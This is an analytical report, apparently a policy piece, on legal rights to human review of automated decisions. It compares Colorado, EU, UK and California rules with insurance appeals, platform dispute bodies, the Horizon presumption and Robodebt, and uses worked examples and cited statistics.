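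One solution is to suspend the decision until the review ends. The August draft included pausing the adverse outcome when possible, according to MultiState. This works best when a decision takes away something the person already has. The adopted rules expressly cover debt collection, and the August draft required the disclosure to give the date, if any, on which an adverse outcome takes effect. If a bank tells a customer on 1 February that it will send her debt to collectors on 1 March, she can ask for review at once, and the bank can wait until the review ends before sending the debt.

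A refusal is harder to pause, because suspending Ana's rejection doesn't give her a flat. The company could keep the flat empty, but at a rent of $1,800 a month, a 45-day wait would cost the landlord $2,700 and leave the next applicant without a home too. A faster review would be much better, and comparing the date of birth on an eviction record with Ana's takes minutes, so the company could do it while the flat is still on the market. An employer could similarly keep one interview slot open for a week, or move a wrongly rejected applicant straight to the next round.

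Pausing also gives people a reason to request reviews they expect to lose. A borrower who knows that the bank is right could gain 45 days. That delay may be acceptable if it protects borrowers whose files are wrong, particularly if each decision can be paused only once. It would be dangerous to pause a decision that protects someone else, such as the suspension of a childminder after a report of violence.

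#### When a company may refuse

The adopted rules list factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable: potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff (National Law Review, 2026). A company that declines to provide a review on these grounds must support its decision with specific evidence.

Placing the burden on the company matters because the company controls some of these factors. A company that trains no reviewers can truthfully say it has none available. If regulators accepted that excuse, companies that prepared less would owe fewer reviews. A temporary shortage of reviewers after an unexpected rise in requests is a better reason, but it would usually justify delaying a review rather than refusing it.

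The reviewers' workload depends heavily on how many people request a review. Suppose an employer rejects 5,000 applicants a year and each review takes 40 minutes. If 3% of them request one, the reviews take 100 hours a year. If 30% do, they take 1,000. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that applicants already use AI tools to apply for more jobs. The same tools could request a review of every rejection, so the higher rate is plausible. The employer could prioritize the requests, for example by starting with those that identify a factual mistake, but it shouldn't let an AI system decide which ones a person reviews.

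The Act also requires deployers to keep records. For a review, the most useful record is one of what the reviewer looked at. Thornhill asked the Department to require this. If Ana's file contains only "reviewed, decision upheld", the Attorney General cannot tell whether the reviewer compared the dates of birth or just clicked a button. The record could be short, listing the documents opened, the point in dispute, what the reviewer found and why the decision did or didn't change.

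#### Objections and limits on enforcement

Business groups objected mainly to the timetable and the scope. AFSA (2026), an association of lenders, warned in September that its members might have two months or less between the final rules and the effective date. In that time, lenders would have to find and train reviewers, give them access to the primary evidence and set up a way to document their work. The Department adopted the rules 43 days before the Act takes effect.

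Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the Department on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to start the rules at least twelve months after publication, or in stages. The Department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that such a statement doesn't bind the Attorney General later and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. This complaint is fair, and applicants face similar uncertainty because they can't tell which refusals the state will pursue. Crenshaw also criticised the lack of a quantitative analysis of compliance costs.

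The objection about time is stronger for a small lender than for a bank that already reviews complaints. It also supports delaying penalties more than delaying reviews. A company could start by reviewing decisions that lead people to lose their home or job, even if it needs another six months before it can review disputes over a security deposit.

Enforcement of the Act is on hold. The AI company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court, and under a court order the Attorney General cannot enforce it until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to file that motion, so the deadline is 17 December if the period runs from 19 November, but it may decide not to file. The rules become final only 20 days after publication, which follows a formal opinion from the Attorney General.

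Even without the order, only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and companies have 60 days to cure a violation. Staney adds that the Act creates no new private right to sue. If a company ignored Ana's request on 2 January, the Act would give her a right to human review but no way to enforce it herself.

### Review rights in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

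The article is much shorter than Colorado's rules and does not specify the reviewer's qualifications or require the organisation to pause the decision. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities adds that the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, including anything new the person supplies. The GDPR's general deadline for responding to requests is one month, which the organisation may extend by two more months if the request is complex.

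In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because her credit was too weak according to an automated assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not suffice, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, such as "with two more years at your address, you would have been accepted".

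An explanation like this shows a person what to check. If she has lived at the address for ten years and the company's example implies that her file lists only one year, she has found the mistake. But the explanation can mislead her when several facts contributed to the decision, because the company can choose which one to vary in its example.

The court also limited the use of trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right of access. Under Colorado's August draft, the deployer could decide on its own to withhold a trade secret, as long as it told the person it was doing so. The EU's approach protects the person better because the company doesn't decide alone whether its secret outweighs their right to an explanation.

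Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not entitle her to have anyone reconsider the decision, even if the explanation shows that a wrong score affected it.

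The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the old ban with a rule that lets organisations make a wider range of significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

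The EU's Platform Work Directive goes furthest, though it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her.

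The directive also protects the staff who oversee these systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. A training requirement cannot stop a platform from overloading a well-trained reviewer with cases or punishing her for reinstating too many couriers. Even with formal authority to uphold complaints, she would have little real power to do so if it would get her fired.

### California's choice between opting out and appealing

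California's privacy rules require a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision either to let people opt out in favor of another process or to let them appeal to a person with authority to overturn the result (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

An applicant who opts out avoids any mistake the system would make about her, but she has to choose before she knows how it will score her. Opting out would help Ana if an earlier landlord had already confused her with the other woman. An applicant who knows nothing about the software has no basis for choosing, and the alternative may be a slow manual review by someone less accurate. An appeal lets an applicant wait for the result, but she may have lost the flat by then, and she has to recognise that something went wrong.

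A business that offers the appeal instead of the opt-out will review only the cases of people who object, which is cheaper than running a second process for everyone who opts out. Offering both would protect people better, and a business may want to do so for decisions that are hard to reverse.

The duty has a large exception for hiring and admissions. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it does not apply if a business uses the technology solely to assess someone's ability to perform, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant could struggle to show that the tool doesn't work, since she would need results from many other applicants. The rules also exempt smaller businesses that do not handle large amounts of personal information, whereas Colorado's Act covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

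Another California bill, SB 947, as introduced in 2026, would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, and would require a person to look for supporting evidence first. For example, if a warehouse manager received a report that a worker was idle for 40 minutes, the manager would have to find out whether the conveyor belt had broken down. Checking beforehand is usually better for the worker than a review a month after her dismissal. But the manager's check may be superficial, so the worker would still need a way to challenge the result.

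### When a person approves every output

Most of these rights depend on how much a person contributed to the decision. Suppose a system recommends rejecting 300 of an employer's 400 job applicants. Ben, a recruiter, sees their names and scores and approves all 300 rejections, spending an average of 10 seconds on each. Clara, a recruiter in another office, receives the same list and has the authority to disagree with it. She reads each application for 5 minutes and approves 297 of the rejections. In both offices, the log shows that a recruiter approved the result.

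Article 22 of the GDPR probably still covers the decisions Ben approved. The data protection authorities' guidance treats token human involvement as no involvement, and Ben had no information on which to base a disagreement. Clara's decisions are not solely automated, so her applicants have no right to review under Article 22(3). The results would probably be the same under UK and California law. California requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Ben fails at least the second requirement, while Clara seems to meet all three.

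The applicants can't see this difference. Ben's and Clara's employers may send identical rejection letters, both truthfully stating that a recruiter made the final decision. An applicant would need the review times, or a witness from inside the company, to show that Ben's approval was a formality. To meet the threshold for her rights to apply, she therefore needs evidence she is unlikely to have.

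The Court of Justice reduced this problem in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued, in effect, that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

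If the employer had bought its scores from an outside company, *SCHUFA* would help Ben's applicants, because he relied only on the scores. It is less clear whether it would help Clara's, because her 99% rate of agreement with the system doesn't show whether she deferred to it. The ruling can also direct requests for review to the company that calculated the score, which can correct the score but can't reverse the rejection, because only the employer can do that.

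Colorado's adopted rules instead presume that an output that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends a person materially influences a decision if the employer reviewed the output before or during the process. Ben and Clara both saw the scores, so the presumption covers both. The employer can rebut it with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information, and had the necessary time, authority and expertise.

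Ben's employer could not show this, but Clara's probably could if she kept notes, in which case her applicants would have no right to review under the Act. Staney reports a similar example from the rules, in which a manager sees AI scores but also studies work samples and interviews every candidate. Colorado's law therefore has no automatic exemption for human involvement, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner emphasise, but good evidence that a human decided independently can still mean that the law does not apply.

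Evidence that the employer decided against the output also counts towards a rebuttal. This makes sense if the evidence concerns the case in dispute, because if an applicant was rejected despite a high score, the score probably wasn't the reason. It would make much less sense to cite Clara's 3 overrides as proof that she thought independently about the other 297. If that counted, an employer could tell recruiters to override a few recommendations each week to build up evidence.

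| Law | If Ben approved the rejection | If Clara approved it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Review, if the applicant can establish that his approval was a formality | No review |
| UK law after the 2025 Act | Review, on the same condition | No review |
| California's privacy rules | Opt-out or appeal, unless the hiring exception applies | Neither |
| Colorado | Review, if commercially reasonable | Same, unless the employer rebuts the presumption |
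| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation only | Explanation only, if she based her decision on the output |

The Platform Work Directive avoids much of the problem because its right to an explanation covers decisions that an automated system made or supported. If Ben and Clara had closed couriers' accounts instead, both groups could also have requested a review.

CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, objected that Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's and could disrupt routine business. The lower threshold will cover more decisions, including some in which the score made little difference. But the employer knows how its recruiters work and the applicant doesn't, so it is fairer to make the employer prove what happened. An employer that already keeps the kind of record described earlier should be able to prove it at little extra cost.

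There is a good argument for treating Clara's cases differently. Employers made mistakes about applicants long before they used AI, and the law rarely gave the applicants a right to a second look. If Clara really decided for herself, it seems arbitrary to give her applicants a right to review but not those of a recruiter who uses no software. However, she may have copied an error from the output without noticing, even after five minutes with the file. If the system listed a degree as missing and she overlooked it on page four, the applicant needs a review as much as Ben's applicants do.

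The rejected applicant whose file nobody opened is an easier case. In the earlier example, a hiring manager looked only at the top 50 of 1,000 ranked applicants. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output can materially influence a decision under the adopted Colorado rules if the employer uses it to filter or narrow the information considered. The applicant ranked 400th would therefore be covered. She would also have a strong case under the GDPR, because her rejection was based only on the software's ranking, even though a person chose the winner.

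AI summaries are more likely than scores or rankings to fall outside Colorado's law, which excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If a summary leaves out an applicant's ten years of relevant work, a recruiter may reject her without seeing a score. The omission would have influenced the decision at least as much as a low ranking, but the employer could argue that it used the tool only to summarise. Her best protection would be to see the summary with her original application, but because of the exclusion she may never learn that the summary exists.

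## Appeals to outside bodies and courts

An insurer that reverses its own decision has to pay for the treatment it refused, and an employer that does so may have to admit that its software is faulty. An outside body has no such reason to uphold the decision. It may have the power to demand records that the deployer would rather not share, and it may recognise the same fault in cases from several deployers.

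Who chooses and pays the outside body can affect how it rules. If an insurer could pick its own reviewer, a reviewer who often ruled against it might lose the work. If the claimant picks and the deployer pays, the reviewer may have an incentive to favor claimants. The main routes of appeal differ on these points and on what the claimant gets.

| Route | Who can start it | Who pays | Is the ruling binding? | Time |
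|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review in Medicare Advantage | Automatic after the insurer rejects an appeal | Medicare | Yes, on the insurer | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Certified dispute body under EU platform law | The user, or whoever reported the content | Mainly the platform | No | 90 days, or 180 if highly complex |
| Court | Someone with a legal claim | The parties, though a winner may recover some costs | Yes | Often years |

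### From a refused treatment to an independent reviewer

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to the US government's own health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require *prior authorization*, meaning approval in advance, for many expensive services, and some use AI to review the requests.

Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a nursing-home stay for a woman with a broken hip. She or her doctor has 65 days to appeal to the insurer, which must give the file to a doctor who took no part in the refusal. The insurer has 30 days to answer, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger her health. If it refuses again, it must send the case to an independent reviewer under contract to Medicare, who has the same deadlines. If the reviewer also rules against her, she can appeal to an administrative law judge, then to Medicare's appeals council and finally to a federal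 court, provided enough money is at stake.

The automatic transfer helps people who are too ill or discouraged to appeal twice. It may also change how insurers handle the first appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (privately run insurance for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Of the three, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends every upheld denial to an outside reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to check their denials more carefully. Other differences between the markets could also affect these rates.

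A faster procedure applies when an insurer stops paying for care that has already begun. The patient normally gets at least two days' notice and can appeal directly to an outside quality organisation, which decides within about a day of receiving her records. One such organisation, Acentra Health, covers 29 states, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026). If a patient stays in a nursing home during the appeal and loses, she may have to pay for the extra days.

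An insurer can try again to end a resident's coverage after she wins an appeal. The Center for Medicare Advocacy cites the board chair of a nursing-home association, who said he had helped residents of his own homes appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". He has a financial interest in these appeals because his homes receive the payments. But if his account is right, a resident who has won repeated appeals could still lose her coverage by missing the deadline for the next one.

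### What the success rate measures

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of these denials, but the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed, which is about 380,000, or 9% of all denials. These figures cover the insurers' own decisions on the first appeal, not the independent reviewer's.

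The success rate of appeals covers only the denials that patients appeal, so a rate of about four in five doesn't show that four in five of all denials are wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 115 and the insurer rightly overturns 93, which is a success rate of 81%. The rate would be the same whether 120 or 700 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. Appeals would have missed 27 wrong denials in the first case and 607 in the second.

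People are probably more likely to appeal when they expect to win. A doctor whose patient's scan clearly meets the insurer's criteria has more reason to spend an hour on the paperwork than one with a borderline case. KFF adds that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document. In that case, the insurer could have been right to refuse based on the file it had, even though the patient was entitled to the care.

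Figures from the government-run part of Medicare partly fit this explanation. In 2022, patients and suppliers appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. But for certain hospital outpatient services, they appealed only 6.6% and won 22.2%, so a low appeal rate does not guarantee strong appeals.

A better way to estimate the error rate is to have outsiders check a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The health department's inspector general published such a check in 2022, using 250 denied requests from one week in June 2019. It found that 13% of denials met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. According to KFF, more than 80% of appeals also succeeded in 2019. The true error rate may have changed since then, but the audit shows that it can be far lower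 than the share of appeals that succeed.

In KFF's data for 2025, large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests. That is about 50% higher than the 2024 rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because KFF weighted the 2025 average by enrolment. UnitedHealth has many members, few requests per member and a high denial rate, so it counts for more in that average than in the 2024 total. The 2025 figures also leave out how many denials patients appealed, and neither year's figures separate denials that involved AI from the rest.

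### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth Group faces a class action over nH Predict, software from its subsidiary naviHealth. The software estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital and gives a target discharge date. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) describes reports from the inspector general that insurers deny this kind of care unusually often.

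The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who fractured his leg and ankle in a fall at home at age 91. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealthcare set targets to keep employees' decisions in line with the software's predictions (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). The complaint bases the 90% on denials reversed on appeal, so even an accurate figure would not measure how often the software is wrong.

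InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that managers wanted employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length predicted by the tool. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. Under such a target, an employee who thought the patient needed another week would have had almost no ability to act on that judgment, despite having the formal authority to do so. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide.

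In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The remaining claims depend on what UnitedHealth promised its members. The lawyers Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the plan's materials said clinicians would make coverage decisions. If the plaintiffs can prove that software made them, UnitedHealth may have broken its contract even if the software was usually right.

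To prove this, the plaintiffs need internal records that patients cannot obtain through an ordinary appeal. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents showing whether the technology was designed to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

The case is still far from a verdict. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. UnitedHealth filed the amended answer three days later. By then the lawsuit was almost three years old, and the court had not decided whether it could proceed as a class action. Lokken's family may eventually receive damages, but the case came too late to get him more therapy.

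### Laws that require a clinician's decision

Some US states now require by law that clinicians decide whether care is medically necessary, as UnitedHealth's plan materials are said to have promised. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI and other software from acting to "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that determination, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may still use software in their reviews, but the software can't base its determination solely on data about groups of patients.

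Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Both laws let insurers use software to approve requests. They work like the one-way rules described earlier, because a person must take responsibility only for decisions that can leave a patient without care. This gives clinicians more time for difficult cases, but the requirement does not cover software approvals of harmful or useless treatments.

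Arizona's wording applies more directly to a reviewer who approves every recommendation without thinking, like Ben in the hiring example. But a patient, like Ben's applicants, can't see how carefully anyone read her file. An outside reviewer can correct the denial without knowing that, while a regulator would need the insurer's records to show that the insurer broke the law.

Neither statute would have protected Lokken, because federal law overrides most state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage. State insurance law also can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves. Medicare has its own rule that a physician or other suitable professional must review a denial based on medical necessity, but it is still difficult to prove that the review was genuine.

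### Complaints about online platforms

Platforms such as Facebook and TikTok use software to find posts that break their rules. One user might want the platform to restore a photo it removed, while another might want it to delete a racist comment that the software missed. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives both users a two-stage procedure for disputing the result.

Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after its decision. The right covers removed posts, suspended accounts and refusals to act on a report, though the smallest companies are exempt. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not fully automate them. Software can still suggest an answer, and a moderator who accepts hundreds of suggestions an hour may give each one little scrutiny.

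Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to any certified out-of-court body. A national regulator certifies these bodies and checks that they are independent, including financially, and don't pay staff according to who wins. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses, and if she loses, she owes the platform nothing unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The body's ruling isn't binding, but both sides have to cooperate in good faith. The user may go to court at any stage.

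#### A year of disputes at one certified body

Appeals Centre Europe is one such body, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It is free for users and started with a grant from a trust that Meta funds. Its staff ask the platform for the disputed content and, taking human rights into account, judge whether the platform followed its own policies, but they don't rule on whether content is illegal.

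The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions. These took 65 days on average. Its staff saw the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them.

| Platform's decision | Cases in which staff reviewed the content | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
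| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The other 7,378 decisions, 72% of the total, were *default decisions*. If a platform doesn't provide the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour without judging the case. Counting default decisions as reversals would raise the overall rate to 88%, but they show only that the platform didn't provide the content in time.

Most defaults concern suspended accounts. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram suspensions. The centre says that platforms sometimes claim they can't find the material, or send only the text of the user's profile. A suspended user may therefore wait two months, receive a decision in her favour and still not learn whether she broke the rules. A court could order the platform to produce the evidence, but few people will sue to recover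 an Instagram account.

The 59% is not representative of all moderation, just as the 81% is not representative of all insurance denials. Nearly half of the reviewed cases concerned alleged hate speech that platforms had left up. At least a third of the reviewed cases came from three civil society organisations, which know the rules and can pick clear violations. The centre overturned the platform in 68% of these organisations' disputes. Platforms can use these decisions to find where their moderation is failing, such as on hate speech in Slovak that automated filters missed, but not to estimate how often they misjudge an ordinary post.

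Users' right to choose a body could also bias decisions, because a body that often rules for users may attract more disputes and so more fees, even though its staff earn nothing extra for each reversal. The centre's results show no clear sign of this bias, since it upheld the platform in 65% of the suspensions and 69% of the misinformation disputes it reviewed. Regulators could test for it by giving the same sample of cases to several bodies.

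A reasonable argument for leaving the rulings non-binding is that a private body selected by the user could otherwise force a platform to publish something without the procedural protections of a court. But non-binding rulings disadvantage the user, because platforms may ignore them and often don't report whether they followed them. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The centre found that the picture complied with Meta's rules, and Meta restored it in March 2026. If Meta had refused, the photographer would have needed a court to compel it.

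### When a court has to weigh a computer's output

A court can compel a deployer to obey, but it must first decide what the computer's output proves. In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

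Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made computer records inadmissible unless the party relying on them could show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing the section, after complaints that prosecutions could fail on a technicality. The Post Office had argued for repeal, according to the Law Gazette.

The Post Office was also prosecuting the people who ran its branches. Suppose its accounting system, Horizon, showed a £10,000 shortfall at a branch, and the subpostmaster said she had taken nothing. Under the presumption, the court could accept the £10,000 figure unless she produced evidence of a fault. But the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the error logs, and she might not know they existed. Being unable to explain the shortfall could then make her look guilty.

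Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette. In a civil case brought by about 550 of them, the High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. Most of the £57.75 million settlement went to legal costs and to the investors who had funded the case. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, partly because the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

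#### The present state of reform

The presumption remains in force despite the scandal. The government asked for evidence on reform in January 2025, and in early 2026 members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption through the Victims and Courts Bill. Their first proposal would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the hardware and software they relied on were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew a revised version on 10 March after the minister promised to pursue a solution through court rules.

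The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers concerned. The drafts are narrower than the Lords' proposal and cover evidence that combines what a person entered into a computer with what the computer produced. They are meant to make parties follow existing law on such evidence. The committee's June minutes list no further discussion of them. Procedural rules of this kind would not abolish the presumption.

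The main objection to abolishing the presumption is practical. The committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. Phone records, camera timestamps and bank statements appear in many trials, usually without dispute about their accuracy. Thimbleby's *Law reform driven by understanding computers* acknowledges that the presumption speeds up litigation by avoiding technical inquiries.

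Lord Arbuthnot answered this objection in the March debate with examples from abroad, according to Westminster Brief's transcript. The minister had told him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols and that India has a strict authentication process. He pointed out that criminal justice still functioned in these countries.

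A narrower rule could meet much of the objection. The presumption could apply until the defendant disputes a particular output. The party relying on that output would then have to disclose known faults, error logs and any manual changes. A subpostmaster would need to say only which balance she disputed and why. This would still not settle how someone can contest an output without proper access to the system, a difficulty Baroness Kidron raised in the same debate, as Parallel Parliament records. The court might need to appoint an expert who can inspect the system.

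#### A working system can still be wrong

Even if a court is right to presume that software is reliable, it may be able to infer little from that about a single case. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce one set of accounts a month, and the software wrongly reports a large shortfall in one set out of 10,000, or 12 a year. If there are also 12 real thefts a year, half of the reported shortfalls are false, although the software is right more than 99.9% of the time. The court therefore needs to know how often reported shortfalls are false, as well as how often the software fails overall.

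For many AI systems, presuming that the computer was operating correctly does not establish that its output was right. Horizon produced false balances because of bugs, but face recognition software can work exactly as designed and still return the wrong person, as in Angela Lipps's case. Evidence that the software was operating correctly would show only that it had compared the images as intended, not that she was the woman in the bank. Courts would do better to treat an AI score like a witness's estimate and weigh it by its known error rate, the information behind it and any evidence that contradicts it.

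### Whether people would challenge a computer

None of these routes helps someone who assumes that a computer must be right. Elina Treyger and colleagues at RAND surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,000 Americans to test whether people assume this. In one scenario, a very well-qualified applicant was turned down for a job. In the other, an unemployed worker was refused benefits and flagged for possible fraud. Some respondents read that a person had made the decision, and others that a computer had.

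Respondents were much more likely to call the process unfair and the results inaccurate when a computer made the decision instead of a human, and about 10 percentage points more likely to say that the process wasn't transparent enough. In the benefits scenario, a third of respondents said they would do nothing if a human made the decision, compared with fewer than a quarter if a computer did. Respondents were also much more willing to appeal a computer's decision, and slightly more willing to sue over it.

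RAND's survey asked about imaginary cases, and answering took no effort. Patients and doctors appeal only about one in nine Medicare Advantage denials. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey described decisions that looked wrong, while many of the Medicare Advantage denials may be correct. RAND's respondents also knew whether a computer had made the decision. A real claimant may see only a letter with an official's name on it, so her distrust of computers would give her no extra reason to object.

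In both scenarios, people were also much more likely to say they would join a class action if a computer had made the decision. Class actions suit software failures because one fault can harm thousands of people whose individual losses are too small to justify hiring a lawyer. In Michigan, thousands of residents joined such a lawsuit after the state's automated unemployment system wrongly accused them of fraud, and the state paid $20 million to settle it.

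## How past disputes are used to correct the system

When a tribunal cancels a debt, the software that calculated it keeps running. If the same mistake affected thousands of people, those who never appeal still owe the money.

Australia's Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme used an automated calculation, not AI. It relied heavily on *income averaging*, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the public inquiry's report. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods, so the scheme spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

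Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she was on benefits from January to June. Averaging would spread her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The department planned to apply its data-matching and debt-raising process to about 867,000 instances, according to a passage of the inquiry's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia.

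People could appeal their debts to the independent Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Bill Shorten, a minister in a later government, told Parliament that from 2016 the tribunal made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). But the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", according to the inquiry's report (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Like reading your own obituary*). Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a 2017 ruling that such debts were legally unenforceable (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). The department kept raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019.

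An agency that reasonably believes a tribunal member has misread the law should appeal, so that a higher body can settle the question for everyone. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would also have made the Robodebt cases public. By accepting its losses, the government avoided that publicity and kept using the method.

The inquiry recommended a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to the department's attention, and another for publishing social security decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, in its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Publication would let later claimants cite earlier rulings. Telling officials about the rulings may achieve less, since the department had already rejected the tribunal's reasoning. Someone also needs the authority to stop the calculation.

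After a successful appeal, a deployer can start by checking whether the same reason applies to anyone else. Correcting the one file is enough if a clerk misread a payslip. But if the appeal succeeded because averaging income cannot prove a debt, the agency has to stop raising debts that way, at least until a higher body rules, and find the people it has already charged.

### How banks learn from their overrides

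EU banking law requires banks to look for patterns in their staff's disagreements with a model. Some banks use their own models to grade borrowers by risk of default, and the grades help determine how much capital the bank must hold against losses. An analyst who moves a borrower to a better grade can therefore reduce the capital the bank must hold.

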